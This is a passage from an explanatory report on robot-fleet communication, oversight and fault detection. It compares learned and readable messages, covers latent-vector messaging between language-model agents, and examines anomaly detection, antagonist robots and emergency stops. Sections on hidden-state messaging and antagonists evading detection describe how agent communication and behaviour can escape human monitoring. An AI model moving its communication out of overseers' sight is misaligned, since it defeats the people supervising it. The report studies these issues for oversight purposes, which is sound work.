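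The researchers compared the agents taught words with agents that did not communicate and with three kinds that invented their own vectors as messages. One kind had no extra guidance, another had to preserve information about what it saw, and the third had to make its vectors resemble encoded language. Over seven runs of each, the agents taught words ended up ahead on all five tasks, although they learned slowly at first on one of the landmark tasks.

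They also sent shorter messages, averaging 1.19 words, while the invented codes used two or four decimal numbers. With a vocabulary of 16 words, for example, a message would average about 5 bits instead of 64 or 128.

Some of the advantage did not come from communication. Agents that learned the language but could not send messages still did better than agents that could do neither. Learning to describe prey apparently helped them pay attention to it. The researchers had also designed the language to mention only what mattered for each task, and most of the competing agents did not get that help. In a warehouse, someone would need to write the rules for what to mention, and the vocabulary would leave out any hazard that person had not thought of.

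Toquebiau and colleagues also built teams from agents trained in different runs. All the communicating teams performed worse as they included agents from more runs, but those taught a language declined only moderately and remained the best. This fits the two-corridor case, where agents from different pairs fail together because each pair has learned its own code.

Bhardwaj let agents invent words from a small set of letters. A speaker saw one of six shapes in red or blue, and a listener had to name the shape and colour from the letters it received.

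| Shape | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal cross | e | a |
| T | ee, eee | aa, aaa |
| Vertical line | b | c |
| Horizontal line | bb, bbb | cc, ccc |
| Upright cross | be | ca |
| Square | d | f |

The code has a pattern. Changing e to a, b to c or d to f turns the word for a red shape into the word for a blue one, and the word for an upright cross combines those for a vertical line and a diagonal cross. Bhardwaj calls the language human-understandable, but a person needs the table to read it, and whoever makes the table has to know what the speaker saw each time.

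The method struggled with a harder task, in which an observer sent a three-letter message to guide a rescuer to a survivor on a three-by-three grid. An alphabet of three letters allowed 27 messages, more than enough for nine squares. The agents settled on only two, AAA and CCC, each for a different part of the grid. The rescuer reached 65 percent of survivors, against 34 percent for the baseline. When Bhardwaj added an obstacle, there were 72 possible arrangements, more than 27 messages could distinguish. The agents developed no stable code, and the rescuer reached 39 percent of survivors, against 32 percent for the baseline.

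### Latent Telepathy: sending what the scout sees

In *Latent Telepathy*, Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026) tested the two-corridor problem with simulated cameras. A hazard blocked one of two corridors at random. A stationary scout could see the hazard, but the navigator that had to choose a corridor could not.

The researchers first trained a network to compress camera images into 64 numbers, using 204,800 simulated images without labels or rewards. They then froze the network and put a copy on each robot. The scout sent its 64 numbers plus two for its position relative to the navigator. Only the navigator's small decision network learned from reward, and its training included no explanation of what the numbers meant. This network chose a corridor once per trip, and a separate, already trained program drove the navigator.

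| Message | Numbers per message | Clear corridor chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed view | 66 | 99.7% |
| The correct answer, as one bit | 66, mostly padding | 98.8% |
| Full camera image | 12,290 | 81.9% |
| Empty | 66, mostly padding | 49.6% |
| Scout's position | 66, mostly padding | 48.4% |
| Scout's planned path | 66, mostly padding | 47.7% |

At ten messages a second and 32 bits per number, sending the compressed view takes about 21 kilobits a second, while sending the full image takes nearly 4 megabits. The full image also did worse, although this result comes from three training runs, one of which never rose above chance. Toquebiau and colleagues also found that agents did worse when they sent everything they observed than when they sent short descriptions. With more data, the receiver has more to sort through to find the relevant part.

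Freezing the network helps a fleet in practice because the same view then always produces the same message, whichever robot sends it. In the two-corridor case, freezing the network would be like fixing *u* before training *w*.

The experiment does not show that the fleet needs a learned message. The scout never moved, so its position and path could not help, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The single correct bit worked as well as the compressed view, and engineers could have provided it as a readable field marked "left corridor blocked". Learned messages should be more useful when engineers cannot list in advance everything that might matter. Wang and colleagues suggest testing richer decisions next.

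They also tested the compression network on a physical robot's camera. They retrained the network for the camera, then used a simple classifier to detect the hazard from the compressed view. The classifier had learned from simulated images and did no better than chance on real ones, so they refitted it on 53 real images. It was then right in all 102 live decisions, from 34 placements of the hazard. A rule that counted red pixels was also right every time. The test shows that compressed images from a real camera can keep enough information to detect the hazard. It does not show that two real robots can cooperate this way, because the robot did not drive or act on a message.

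### Hidden vectors between language models

The case for doing without readable messages is most developed for language models that work together as software agents. A language model computes with long lists of numbers called hidden states and converts them into text one word or word fragment at a time. A second model converts the text back into numbers. Sending the hidden states directly skips both conversions.

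*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods of this kind. A word fragment carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state has room for more than 40,000. A hidden state can therefore preserve the alternatives open to a model and their probabilities, which are lost when the model picks a word. These figures measure capacity, and the information delivered may be much smaller. For example, the message in Latent Telepathy had room for 2,112 bits, but the navigator needed only one.

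Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built a system called Interlat, in which one model plans and sends its hidden states to another that acts. They tested it mainly on simulated household tasks. With an acting model of 7 billion parameters, the success rates were:

| Message to the acting model | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% |
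| The plan as text | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| None | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Hidden states from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Eight hidden states, after training to compress | 66.4% | 60.5% |

The full hidden states did best, but a model trained separately on complete written plans came close on new tasks, at 64.9 percent. On mathematics problems, that kind of training did better than Interlat overall, at 38.4 percent to 36.9 percent, but Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

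Compressing the message to eight hidden states cut the time to produce it from 9.19 seconds to 0.39, or to 0.20 in a faster version. This speedup is the most attractive result for a fleet, because a robot moving at 2 metres a second covers 18 metres in 9.19 seconds and less than one metre in 0.39. But on new tasks, the compressed message did no better than sending no message.

In *HyLaT*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents send their reasoning as six hidden vectors and their conclusion as text, a compromise between learned and readable messages. Three agents discussed questions over two rounds. The researchers also trained text-only and vector-only versions on the same data.

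| Version | Average accuracy | Tokens generated per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 s |
| Hybrid | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 s |
| Vectors only | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 s |

The hybrid lost little accuracy and was almost four times as fast as text. A person can read each agent's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it.

These language-model results all come from agents that answered questions or acted in simulation, where a slow or lost message cannot cause a physical crash. Liu recommends hidden vectors for closely linked agents with compatible models, when speed matters and no user needs to see the exchange. Text suits human oversight and cooperation between organisations. Warehouses that buy robots from several manufacturers usually need both oversight and cooperation, and robots from different makers are unlikely to share the same hidden states.

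### Finding out what a learned message means

Researchers can use a probe to look for known facts in a message. A probe is a simple program that predicts a fact from the message's numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the probe might predict a hazard.

A probe's score means little without a baseline. Before freezing their network, Wang and colleagues checked how well a probe could tell from a compressed view whether a hazard was visible. It was right 93.5 percent of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 85.7 percent of the time. A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for, so it can confirm that a message includes the hazard without revealing what else the message contains.

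Translation goes further by matching whole messages to phrases, as Bhardwaj's table of shapes does on a small scale. Translation works when each meaning has its own cluster of messages. Toquebiau and colleagues measured this with a score that is near 1 when the clusters are distinct and near 0 when they overlap. The agents taught words scored 0.59 on the internal vectors from which they made their messages. The agents whose vectors only had to resemble encoded language scored 0.06, so a translator would often have to guess between several phrases.

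Neither method shows whether the receiver uses the information. To find out, researchers have to change the message and see whether the receiver acts differently. When Toquebiau and colleagues inserted "north" by hand, agents became more likely to go north. The effect of "west" was less clear because those agents already tended to go that way. When Wang and colleagues blanked the navigator's message, replaced it with noise or swapped in one from another trip, its choices became roughly as accurate as chance. Similarly, when Du and colleagues swapped hidden states, the acting model did no better with a plan for a different task than with no plan.

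### A message that changed the steering but not the route

An earlier version of Latent Telepathy shows why it matters which action researchers watch. The scout sent the navigator one bit identifying the blocked corridor, and the navigator chose its speed and direction ten times a second. Any probe would have found which corridor was blocked from that message. Flipping the bit changed how the navigator steered and cut its rate of reaching the goal from 100 to 41 percent, but the navigator entered the same corridor every time, whichever one was blocked.

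The navigator never learned to use the bit for its route because it had almost never tried the other corridor in training. To reach that corridor, it had to move 1.25 metres sideways in about 30 steps of at most 5 centimetres each, which meant averaging 83 percent of full sideways speed. Its random variations had a standard deviation of 0.601 per step, but over 30 steps they mostly cancelled out, so the average had a standard deviation of only 0.601 ÷ √30 = 0.11. The required average was about 7.6 standard deviations away (0.83 ÷ 0.11), which would happen by chance about once in a hundred trillion attempts. The problem was fixed by having the navigator make one explicit choice between corridors, because it then tried both from the start.

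A supervisor who saw that bit on a screen would have been able to read it but would have misjudged what the robot would do. The useful test for a fleet is to change the message and see whether a decision that matters for safety also changes, such as which corridor a robot enters or whether it stops.

### Whether readable messages make a fleet easier to oversee

Nobody can read the messages of a large fleet as they arrive, so readable messages alone do not provide oversight, though people often treat them as if they did. If the 1,700 robots on a grid like Ocado's used VDA 5050 and sent only the minimum of one report every 30 seconds, a supervisor would receive about 57 reports a second, each with dozens of fields.

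Readable messages can also leave out important information. In the hybrid system of Mou and colleagues, the text gives the conclusion while the reasoning stays in the vectors. The other agents receive both, so a vector could influence them in ways the text does not reveal. In VDA 5050, a supervisor can see that the dispatcher has held a vehicle at a junction but not what the vehicle is waiting for.

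The text that is easiest to read may have no effect on the robot. VDA 5050 allows an order to carry a plain-language description, but only for display, and software must not base decisions on it. If someone labels an order "pallet to dock 4" but its points lead to dock 7, the vehicle will drive to dock 7, and a supervisor who checks only the labels won't notice the error.

Readable messages are still useful, even though these are good reasons not to count a readable screen as supervision. A program can check all 57 of those reports each second and alert a person only when two vehicles have clearance for the same stretch. The people who wrote the check can explain it to a regulator. A check on learned vectors would usually need another trained network, which would make its own mistakes.

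Readable records also help after an accident. An investigator can use time-stamped orders and reports to work out which stretch the dispatcher had released and whether the vehicle acknowledged a cancellation. Learned messages can also provide some evidence, because an investigator could replay them to the receiving network and see whether altering them changes its action. This requires the exact version of the network that was running that day. A company that retrains its robots every week would have to keep every version, along with a record of what each robot observed.

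Fleets could use learned messages to suggest actions and readable ones to authorise them. VDA 5050 already supports much of this. In some zones, a robot must send any new path to the dispatcher and wait for permission before taking it. If no answer comes, the robot must treat the request as refused. A robot could choose a detour based on a vector from a scout, then request permission this way. A program would check the path against the other vehicles' paths without decoding the vector.

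This ties the readable message to the robot's movement more closely than in Mou and colleagues' system, because the robot must wait for the dispatcher's approval before taking the detour. The program can still approve a bad detour if the scout's vector was wrong and the path is free of other vehicles. Waiting also takes time, so the arrangement suits route changes better than emergency swerves.

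## Detecting faults that show only across the fleet

A program that checks every VDA 5050 message can find two vehicles with clearance for the same stretch, but it will miss the fault if every vehicle's position is slightly wrong. Such a fault is a fleet-level anomaly, visible in the pattern across robots although each robot may look normal alone. To find it, software has to compare the robots with one another, with their own past or with something outside the fleet, depending on what has gone wrong.

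| What is wrong | How one robot looks | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| One robot is broken | Different from the others | The robot with its neighbours |
| All robots have the same fault | Normal, because all have changed together | The fleet with its past or an outside reference |
| Robots block one another | Healthy, but waiting | Which robot is waiting for which |
| One robot sends false data | Plausible | Its reports with what other robots observe |

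Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) explain in *Bugs with Features* that if a robot in a flock stalls and its neighbours keep trying to stay close to it, they stall too, and the standstill can spread through the group. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) note in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* that swarms cope much better with a dead robot than with a partly broken one, which can go on sending bad information. A setup mistake can also affect many robots at once, as happened at a drone show in Orlando in 2024.

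Gridlock is the easiest of these problems to define exactly. The dispatcher can record which robot each stopped robot is waiting for. If A is waiting for B, B for C and C for A, none of them will move, and a program can find that loop in a fraction of a second. Ordinary warehouse congestion may form no loop, so the program also has to track an average, such as waiting time per robot. A similar measure would have detected the stopped cars during the San Francisco blackout, when each car had a reason to stop but an unusual number stopped at once.

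### Why rare false alarms add up

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots, software checks each one every second, and a healthy robot has a one-in-a-million chance of failing any one check. One robot alone would raise a false alarm about every 12 days. The whole fleet undergoes 3.6 million checks an hour, so the supervisor gets about 3.6 false alarms an hour, or 29 in an eight-hour shift. If one robot a day breaks, about 86 of every 87 alarms are false, and a supervisor used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

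Requiring two failed checks in a row reduces false alarms. If healthy robots failed checks at random, the chance of one failing both would be one in a trillion, and a false alarm would come about once in 32 years. But a robot that drives past a shiny surface may fail five checks in a row, so the real improvement is smaller, and a company can learn how much smaller only by measuring it. The second check also delays every real alarm by a second.

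### A drift that no single robot shows

The supervisor could also reduce false alarms by loosening each robot's limit, but small faults would then go unnoticed. Suppose that every robot's distance readings drift by 0.2 standard deviations. No single check will reveal the drift because the readings ordinarily vary by much more than that. If the errors follow a bell curve and the check looks for high readings, false alarms would rise from 3.6 to about 9.5 an hour, but each one would look like any other false alarm.

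The fleet's average reading varies far less than a single robot's readings. If the errors are independent, the average of 1,000 readings has a standard error (its typical random error) of 1 ÷ √1,000, or 0.032, standard deviations. The drift of 0.2 standard deviations therefore moves the average by 0.2 ÷ 0.032 = 6.3 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

Robots in one building share a floor, a map and the same changes in temperature, so their errors are rarely independent. If the errors of any two of *n* robots have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error of the average, in standard deviations, is:

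√((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*)

| Correlation between two robots' errors | Standard error of the average | Size of the drift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 6.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.6 |

A correlation of 0.01 between robots is far too small to notice in two of them, but it makes the drift hard to tell from the effect of a warm afternoon. Adding robots barely helps, because the standard error of the fleet average can't fall below √0.01 = 0.1. At this correlation, the average moves as far as the drift by chance about once in 18 readings. Software that wrongly assumes the robots are independent would treat each of these movements as a near-impossible event.

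An outside reference avoids much of the difficulty. If engineers have surveyed a marker on the floor, each robot can measure its distance from the marker whenever it passes, and a fault they all share will show as the same error in every robot's measurements.

### Comparing a robot with its neighbours

According to *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms with an Artificial Antibody Population Model* (O'Keeffe, 2024), most research on detecting faults in swarms judges whether a robot is behaving normally by comparing it with the others. Engineers therefore don't need to define normal behaviour in advance, and the standard changes with the task. For example, if a whole group slows down on wet ground, a slow robot is not an outlier.

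A simple version has each robot send a regular signal, and the others treat silence as a fault. This misses a robot that is stuck but still transmitting. Shefi and colleagues therefore have robots watch one another with cameras. A moving robot has trouble judging a neighbour's speed because its own movement also shifts the picture, so in their method it works in two phases:

1. The robot pauses briefly, so that any movement in the picture comes from its neighbours, and marks those that are too slow.
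2. It drives on and avoids the marked robots, so that they can't hold it back.

A healthy robot that pauses looks broken to the others. Shefi and colleagues keep the pauses short and add some randomness to how robots respond to marked neighbours, which limits the damage from mistakes. They tested the method only in simulation, with groups of 40 robots, for example. It kept the healthy robots moving in a common direction despite severe faults. They mainly measured this common movement, so the result is better evidence about keeping a swarm moving than about how reliably an alarm would reach a supervisor.

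### The artificial antibody model

O'Keeffe's method is for robots that wear out gradually, for example as dust collects in their motors. It borrows from the immune system, which has to attack infections while tolerating the body's own cells. For motor faults, each robot follows these steps:

1. It records its speed, turning rate and power use in five-second pieces and stores each piece that differs enough from those it already has. These pieces are the "artificial antibodies".
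2. Every 50 seconds, it compares each stored piece with its own last 50 seconds of behaviour and with those of the other robots.
3. It raises a piece's score for matching its own behaviour and lowers it for matching the others'.
4. If a score passes 1, the robot reports a fault. The piece can then go into a shared library of known faults, which raises the scores of similar pieces in future.

With O'Keeffe's settings for motors, the change in a score at each round is:

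*s*(1 + 0.24*f*) − 0.3*n* − 1.2

Here *s* is the strength of the match with the robot's own behaviour, *f* is the best match with a known fault, and *n* is the total of the matches with other robots.

Suppose a worn motor gives a match of *s* = 3, no other robot behaves this way and the library is empty. The score rises by 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, and the robot reports a fault at once. If two other robots have the same wear and also match at 3, then *n* is 6 and the change is 3 − 1.8 − 1.2 = 0, so the shared wear goes undetected. If the library contains a similar fault that matches at *f* = 1, the score rises by 0.72 a round and passes 1 in the second round, so stored records of earlier faults can help a robot detect a fault that it shares with its neighbours.

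In simulations with ten robots, one of them wearing out, the model flagged worn motors for 64 to 78 percent of the time they needed repair without a library from earlier runs, and 79 to 86 percent with one. Healthy robots typically spent no time under a false alarm. But the model typically flagged motors late, at 40 to 60 percent of full condition, while O'Keeffe found that robots did best when they went for repair at about 75 percent. One version for worn sensors also raised many brief false alarms.

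False alarms became more common once six or more of the ten robots were wearing out, because the healthy ones had become the outliers. Even so, when every robot in a swarm of 10 or 20 was wearing out, the swarm collected 70 to 97 percent as many items as it did with ideally timed repairs. O'Keeffe used no real robots. A check every 50 seconds is frequent enough to schedule maintenance, but an Ocado robot could travel 200 metres between two checks.

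### When every sensor gets worse

If all the robots wear out in the same way, comparing them doesn't reveal the wear. In *BayesCPF* (Chin and Pinciroli, 2025), each robot estimates how inaccurate its own sensor has become. The robots drive over black and white tiles and work out what share of the floor is black. If that share is *f* and a sensor is right with probability *b*, a robot sees black with probability *bf* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*).

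Suppose 70 percent of the tiles are black and every sensor's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent. The robots will see black 62 percent of the time. If they still assume 90 percent accuracy, they will all calculate the same wrong figure, that 65 percent of the floor is black. The readings alone can't reveal the fault, because sensors with 90 percent accuracy would also report black 62 percent of the time on a floor that is 65 percent black.

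Chin and Pinciroli resolve this by giving the robots a starting accuracy and a model of how accuracy declines. Each robot uses its current accuracy estimate to judge how much of the floor is black, shares the result with its neighbours, and uses the combined result to update that estimate. In simulations and with physical robots, this worked about as well as knowing the true accuracy, especially when the starting assumptions were right. It worked less well when black and white tiles were almost equally common. On a floor that is exactly half black, a robot sees black half the time however bad its sensor is, so its readings contain no information about the sensor's accuracy.

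### Faults that come and go

An intermittent fault, such as a position signal that fails among tall buildings, may disappear before a slow check runs. Oğuz and colleagues look for these faults by sending the same information along different routes. Their robots fly in formation behind a leader, and each follower gets position data from robots closer to the leader. Before anything goes wrong, it also sets up backup routes. It then repeats four steps:

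1. It collects equal numbers of readings from the main route and the backups.
2. For each backup, it calculates how much better a fault explains the main readings than ordinary noise does.
3. If that number is unusually high for at least half of the backups, it switches to a backup route.
4. It stays there for a minimum time and returns once the numbers have settled.

A test of the method used 20 simulated robots with false offsets in their position data. When one of the robots supplying data to a follower was faulty and there was little radio noise, the method detected only 27 percent of faults at a fault probability of 1 percent, and it raised false alarms in 33 percent of cases. At a fault probability of 35 percent, it detected about 75 percent of faults, and false alarms fell to about 10 percent. Rare faults are harder to detect because they barely change a batch of readings. A central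 detector that received all the data was 10 to 30 percentage points more accurate when faults were rare or radio noise was heavy.

Oğuz and colleagues also simulated 200 robots. Without the method, the whole formation broke up within 25 seconds at a fault probability of 10 percent. With it, nearly all the robots held formation until a 20-second burst raised the probability to 35 percent, and about half were lost by the end of the burst. They attribute the losses to the number of undetected faults, but their example doesn't support this well, because it has 4 undetected faults per 100 chances before the burst and 3.5 during it. Errors accumulated throughout, so some robots may already have been close to the limit when the burst began.

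The method assumes that the leader is sound and that at least one route is free of faults. A jammer that affects every route would break the second assumption.

### Robots that send false data

A hijacked robot can send false values that look reasonable. As one defence, every robot can ignore the most extreme values it receives. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues analysed this rule in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013). Engineers choose *F*, the number of neighbours sending false values that they want to tolerate. Each robot discards up to *F* of the values above its own and up to *F* of those below, starting with the most extreme, and averages the rest with its own value.

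For example, suppose a robot estimates the temperature at 10.0 degrees and its neighbours send 9.8, 9.9, 10.1, 10.2 and 50. A plain average of all six values gives 16.7. With *F* = 1, the robot drops 50 and 9.8 and averages the rest to get 10.05. A robot that sends false values can still raise the result slightly by sending 10.2, but it can't push the properly working robots' estimates outside the range of their own starting values.

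The rule needs many connections between robots. In a line where each robot hears only the ones directly ahead and behind, a robot with one higher and one lower neighbour discards both and learns nothing. Agreement is guaranteed if, for any two separate groups of robots in the network, at least one robot in one of the groups hears from 2*F* + 1 robots outside its own group. For *F* = 1, that is three robots. One may be lying and the rule may discard another, which still leaves one honest value. If all robots can hear one another, five are enough to tolerate one liar, and 41 to tolerate ten.

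The rule also discards correct but extreme values. The first drone to detect a gas leak would send a reading far above the rest, so its neighbours would ignore it. The rule therefore works better for computing shared averages than for passing on warnings.

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo tried a different defence in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023). Byzantine robots send wrong or misleading information. The robots kept a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot could rewrite. A robot had to spend digital tokens to contribute a reading, and a program on the blockchain rewarded robots whose readings fitted the others. Harmful robots soon ran out of tokens and lost influence. The researchers ran the system on up to 24 physical robots and simulated more than 100.

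Unlike the discard rule, this defence takes past behaviour into account, so a robot that keeps sending false reports eventually loses its influence. It still relies on the majority being right. If most of the sensors had the same fault, the accurate robots would lose their tokens. Chin and Pinciroli also note that blockchain methods need a lot of computing power, which small robots often lack.

### Learning to recognise an antagonist

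A robot can also mislead a swarm by the way it moves. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) study robots that spread out to watch an area. Each robot moves towards the middle of the part of the area that is closer to it than to any other robot. An antagonist can hide a place by driving to it, because the others will move away and leave it in control there.

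Wenger and colleagues trained a neural network only on simulated normal behaviour, so they didn't have to guess how an antagonist would act. Every three seconds, the network estimates how likely each robot's latest move is, given the shape of the area and the positions of the other robots. The software averages the logarithms of these likelihoods and flags a robot whose average is too low.

Averaging matters because of the same arithmetic that produces 3.6 false alarms an hour. If each move by a normal robot had a 5 percent chance of looking unusual, and one such move were enough to flag the robot, 92 percent of normal robots would be flagged within 50 independent moves.

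The tests covered five kinds of antagonist. One drove straight to its target, one behaved normally at first and then crept there, two biased their movement towards it to different degrees, and one sent false positions until it arrived. In simulation, the software caught at least 80 percent of each kind and wrongly flagged fewer than 5 percent of normal robots. Results on real robots were slightly worse. In the small real arena, the robot that had sent false positions sometimes escaped detection because the jump to its true position was short. An antagonist could also stop being flagged by behaving normally for a while, which raised its average.

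A 5 percent false-alarm rate is still high for a large fleet. With 50 normal robots for each antagonist, the software could flag 2.5 normal robots for every 0.8 antagonists it correctly flags, so about three quarters of its flags would be wrong. A supervisor should treat a flag as a reason to look at a robot, not to shut it down.

| | O'Keeffe | Oğuz and colleagues | Wenger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
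| Robots | Up to 20, simulated | 20 and 200, simulated | 3–20 simulated, 3–5 real |
| Faults | Worn or failed motors and sensors | Intermittent position errors | Five kinds of antagonist |
| Detection | 79–86% of the time a worn motor needs repair, with a library | 27% when faults are rare, about 75% when common | At least 80% of each kind in simulation |
| False alarms | Typically none for worn motors | 33% when faults are rare, about 10% when common | Under 5% of normal robots in simulation |
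| Delay | One check every 50 s | Time to collect a batch of readings | 30–60 s until detection rates level off |

The detection rates in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The delays are more informative because they show that these methods mostly detect faults soon enough for a person to respond.

### Detectors that call a person

Many newer robots run learned policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images into movements. It is hard to list in advance all the ways these policies can fail. Sirius-Fleet, which Huihan Liu and colleagues presented in 2024, predicts what a robot's next actions will lead to and calls a person if the result looks like a failure or an unfamiliar situation. It adjusts its criteria as the robots improve, so it calls people less often over time.

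SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) uses data from inside the policy network to compute a single score for the likelihood of failure. It learns from successful and failed attempts at some tasks and can then score attempts at tasks it has not seen. Engineers can use past successes to set the score that triggers an alarm, so that only a chosen share of successful attempts would trigger one.

SAFE scores one robot at a time, so a fleet also needs a check on the pattern of calls for help across all its robots. Suppose 100 robots each call once an hour, and a software update raises this to 1.3 times an hour. Nobody watching one robot would notice, but calls across the fleet would rise from 100 to 130 an hour. If calls are independent, that increase is three times the usual random variation.

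A busy day could cause the same rise. If the company updates only half the robots, both halves face the same conditions, and after five hours it can expect about 325 calls from the updated half and 250 from the other. That difference is also about three times the random variation. The comparison takes longer, but it rules out a busy day as the cause, and only half the fleet gets the faulty update.

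### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The National Transportation Safety Board's factual text on the first drone, which NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive, reproduces, and its text on the second, also at NTSB Reports, give this sequence:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstacle |
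| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet (46 metres) west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with it ends about 160 feet (49 metres) east of the crane |

The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane reached about 197. Amazon's crews normally scanned twice a day, so the next scan was not due until about midday.

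A bad motor could have explained the loss of one drone, but the useful step would have been to stop further departures on that route before anyone knew the cause. The second drone departed 7 minutes and 22 seconds after the first drone's data ended, more than twice the 162 seconds that Mutzenich and colleagues give for understanding an unexplained failure remotely. After it took off, only 103 seconds remained to act. The factual texts do not explain why it was allowed to leave. The crane operator had felt the first impact and was checking the crane when the second drone hit it, so a quick way for outsiders to reach the drone company might also have helped.

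Amazon told CNN that it had found nothing wrong with the drones or their technology and had added inspections for moving obstacles such as cranes, DroneDJ reported. It planned to resume deliveries two days after the collisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). A pilots' association argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Amazon and the association could both be right, because each drone may have worked as designed while the company's procedures sent the second down a route where the first had just crashed.

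Two drones of the same model crashed four minutes apart during tests in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* lists the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that the first drone's propellers shut down 217 feet up because its software registered it as on the ground. It attributes the faulty sensor readings to rain, but FLYING reports that the safety board's final report found no rain in the area that day.

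The Arizona crashes involved a shared obstacle and the Oregon crashes involved a shared software fault, but in both places the timing alone was a warning. If a fleet loses one drone a month on average and the losses are independent, the chance that a second loss follows within ten minutes of the first is about 1 in 4,300. When two losses come that close together, a company can therefore stop further takeoffs before it knows the cause.

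Timing helps less when incidents are far apart. Betz (2026) reports in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that an Amazon drone hit a cable in Texas in 2025, and another hit power lines and a garage near Detroit in November 2026. To find out whether the drones generally have trouble with thin cables, engineers would have to compare what the drones hit and what their sensors detected across incidents, including near misses that were never reported to a regulator.

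## Stopping, constraining and falling back

When a supervisor learns of a fault in a warehouse fleet, stopping the robots usually works. But a drone that stops its motors falls, and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Operators therefore need several ways to intervene, as well as software that keeps the robots safe until someone intervenes.

### Five ways to intervene

| Intervention | Delay after the command | Reach | New dangers |
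|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one robot | Message time plus braking, about 2 s for a fast warehouse robot | One robot and any queuing behind it | It blocks a lane |
| Pause an area | The same, if every message arrives | All robots in the area | Jams form at the edges, and robots inside may block a rescue |
| Change the goal | Seconds to minutes | The robots working on that goal | Joint tasks stop halfway, or a swarm splits as it turns |
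| Recall the fleet | The length of the journey home | Every robot with a working link and enough battery | Robots crowd the same routes and landing places |
| Cut power | Almost none for the motors, but the robot keeps moving | Every robot on that switch | Drones fall, and robots may drop loads or lose steering |

These delays add to the time the supervisor needs to notice the problem and choose a response. Changing the goal can be especially slow. When Meyer and colleagues directed robots by drawing on a map, the robots took about 40 seconds to move away from a new hazard. HECTOR applies changes only to tasks that robots have not yet started.

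A recall is slow because the robots have to share the way home. If 500 drones land at one site, one every two seconds, the last lands almost 17 minutes after the order. The batteries in the Fort Campbell drones lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so a recall on that scale would need several landing sites.

Cutting power is a fast but crude way to stop a robot. A drone 60 metres up takes about 3.5 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance. If it is flying horizontally at 5 metres a second when its motors stop, it lands about 17 metres further on. Someone who cuts the power because a drone is heading for a crowd may therefore drop it into that crowd.

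US drone shows recall a stray drone before cutting its power. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), issued to the show company Sky Elements in June, requires two geofences, which are boundaries that software enforces by position. A drone that crosses the inner geofence must return home or land. If it crosses the outer one, its motors must shut off. The drone can then fall on a strip of ground beyond the outer geofence that is closed to spectators.

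### Waiting for a swarm to settle

Robots in a swarm need time to agree on a direction after each command, so a supervisor who keeps correcting them can make things worse. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) examines this effect. Under neglect benevolence, a swarm may do better if the operator waits a while before giving the next command.

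In their simulation, each robot misread a commanded heading by a random amount. Every two seconds, it then replaced its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours'. Suppose that three robots in a row receive the order to go north, and that only the middle one can sense both of the others. Their headings, in degrees east of north, might change like this:

| Time after the command | Left robot | Middle robot | Right robot | Spread |
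|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 | 0 | −30 | 90 |
| 2 s | 30 | 10 | −15 | 45 |
| 4 s | 20 | 8 | −3 | 23 |
| 6 s | 14 | 9 | 3 | 11 |

The robots end up moving together, about 9 degrees off course. If a supervisor sends a new command to correct this, each robot could misread that command too, and the spread may jump back to 90 degrees.

Walker and colleagues had 21 people steer 40 simulated robots in search of coloured targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the group together helped. In two of the three conditions, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots, and the display lagged 10 seconds behind them. In one of those two, the screen also showed the robots' predicted positions.

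| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait between commands. Their swarms held together better but found fewer targets, so the experiment is stronger evidence that waiting keeps a swarm together than that it improves the mission. The prediction removed most of the loss in targets found, and people using it gave about a third fewer commands than in the condition without delay.

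None of this is a reason to delay stopping the robots in an emergency. In the experiment, a stop command switched off the motors without the robots having to agree on anything first.

### Safety filters and the barrier condition

A safety filter checks the commands that a robot's movement-planning software sends to the motors and corrects any that would break a set limit. Many filters use a rule called a control barrier function.

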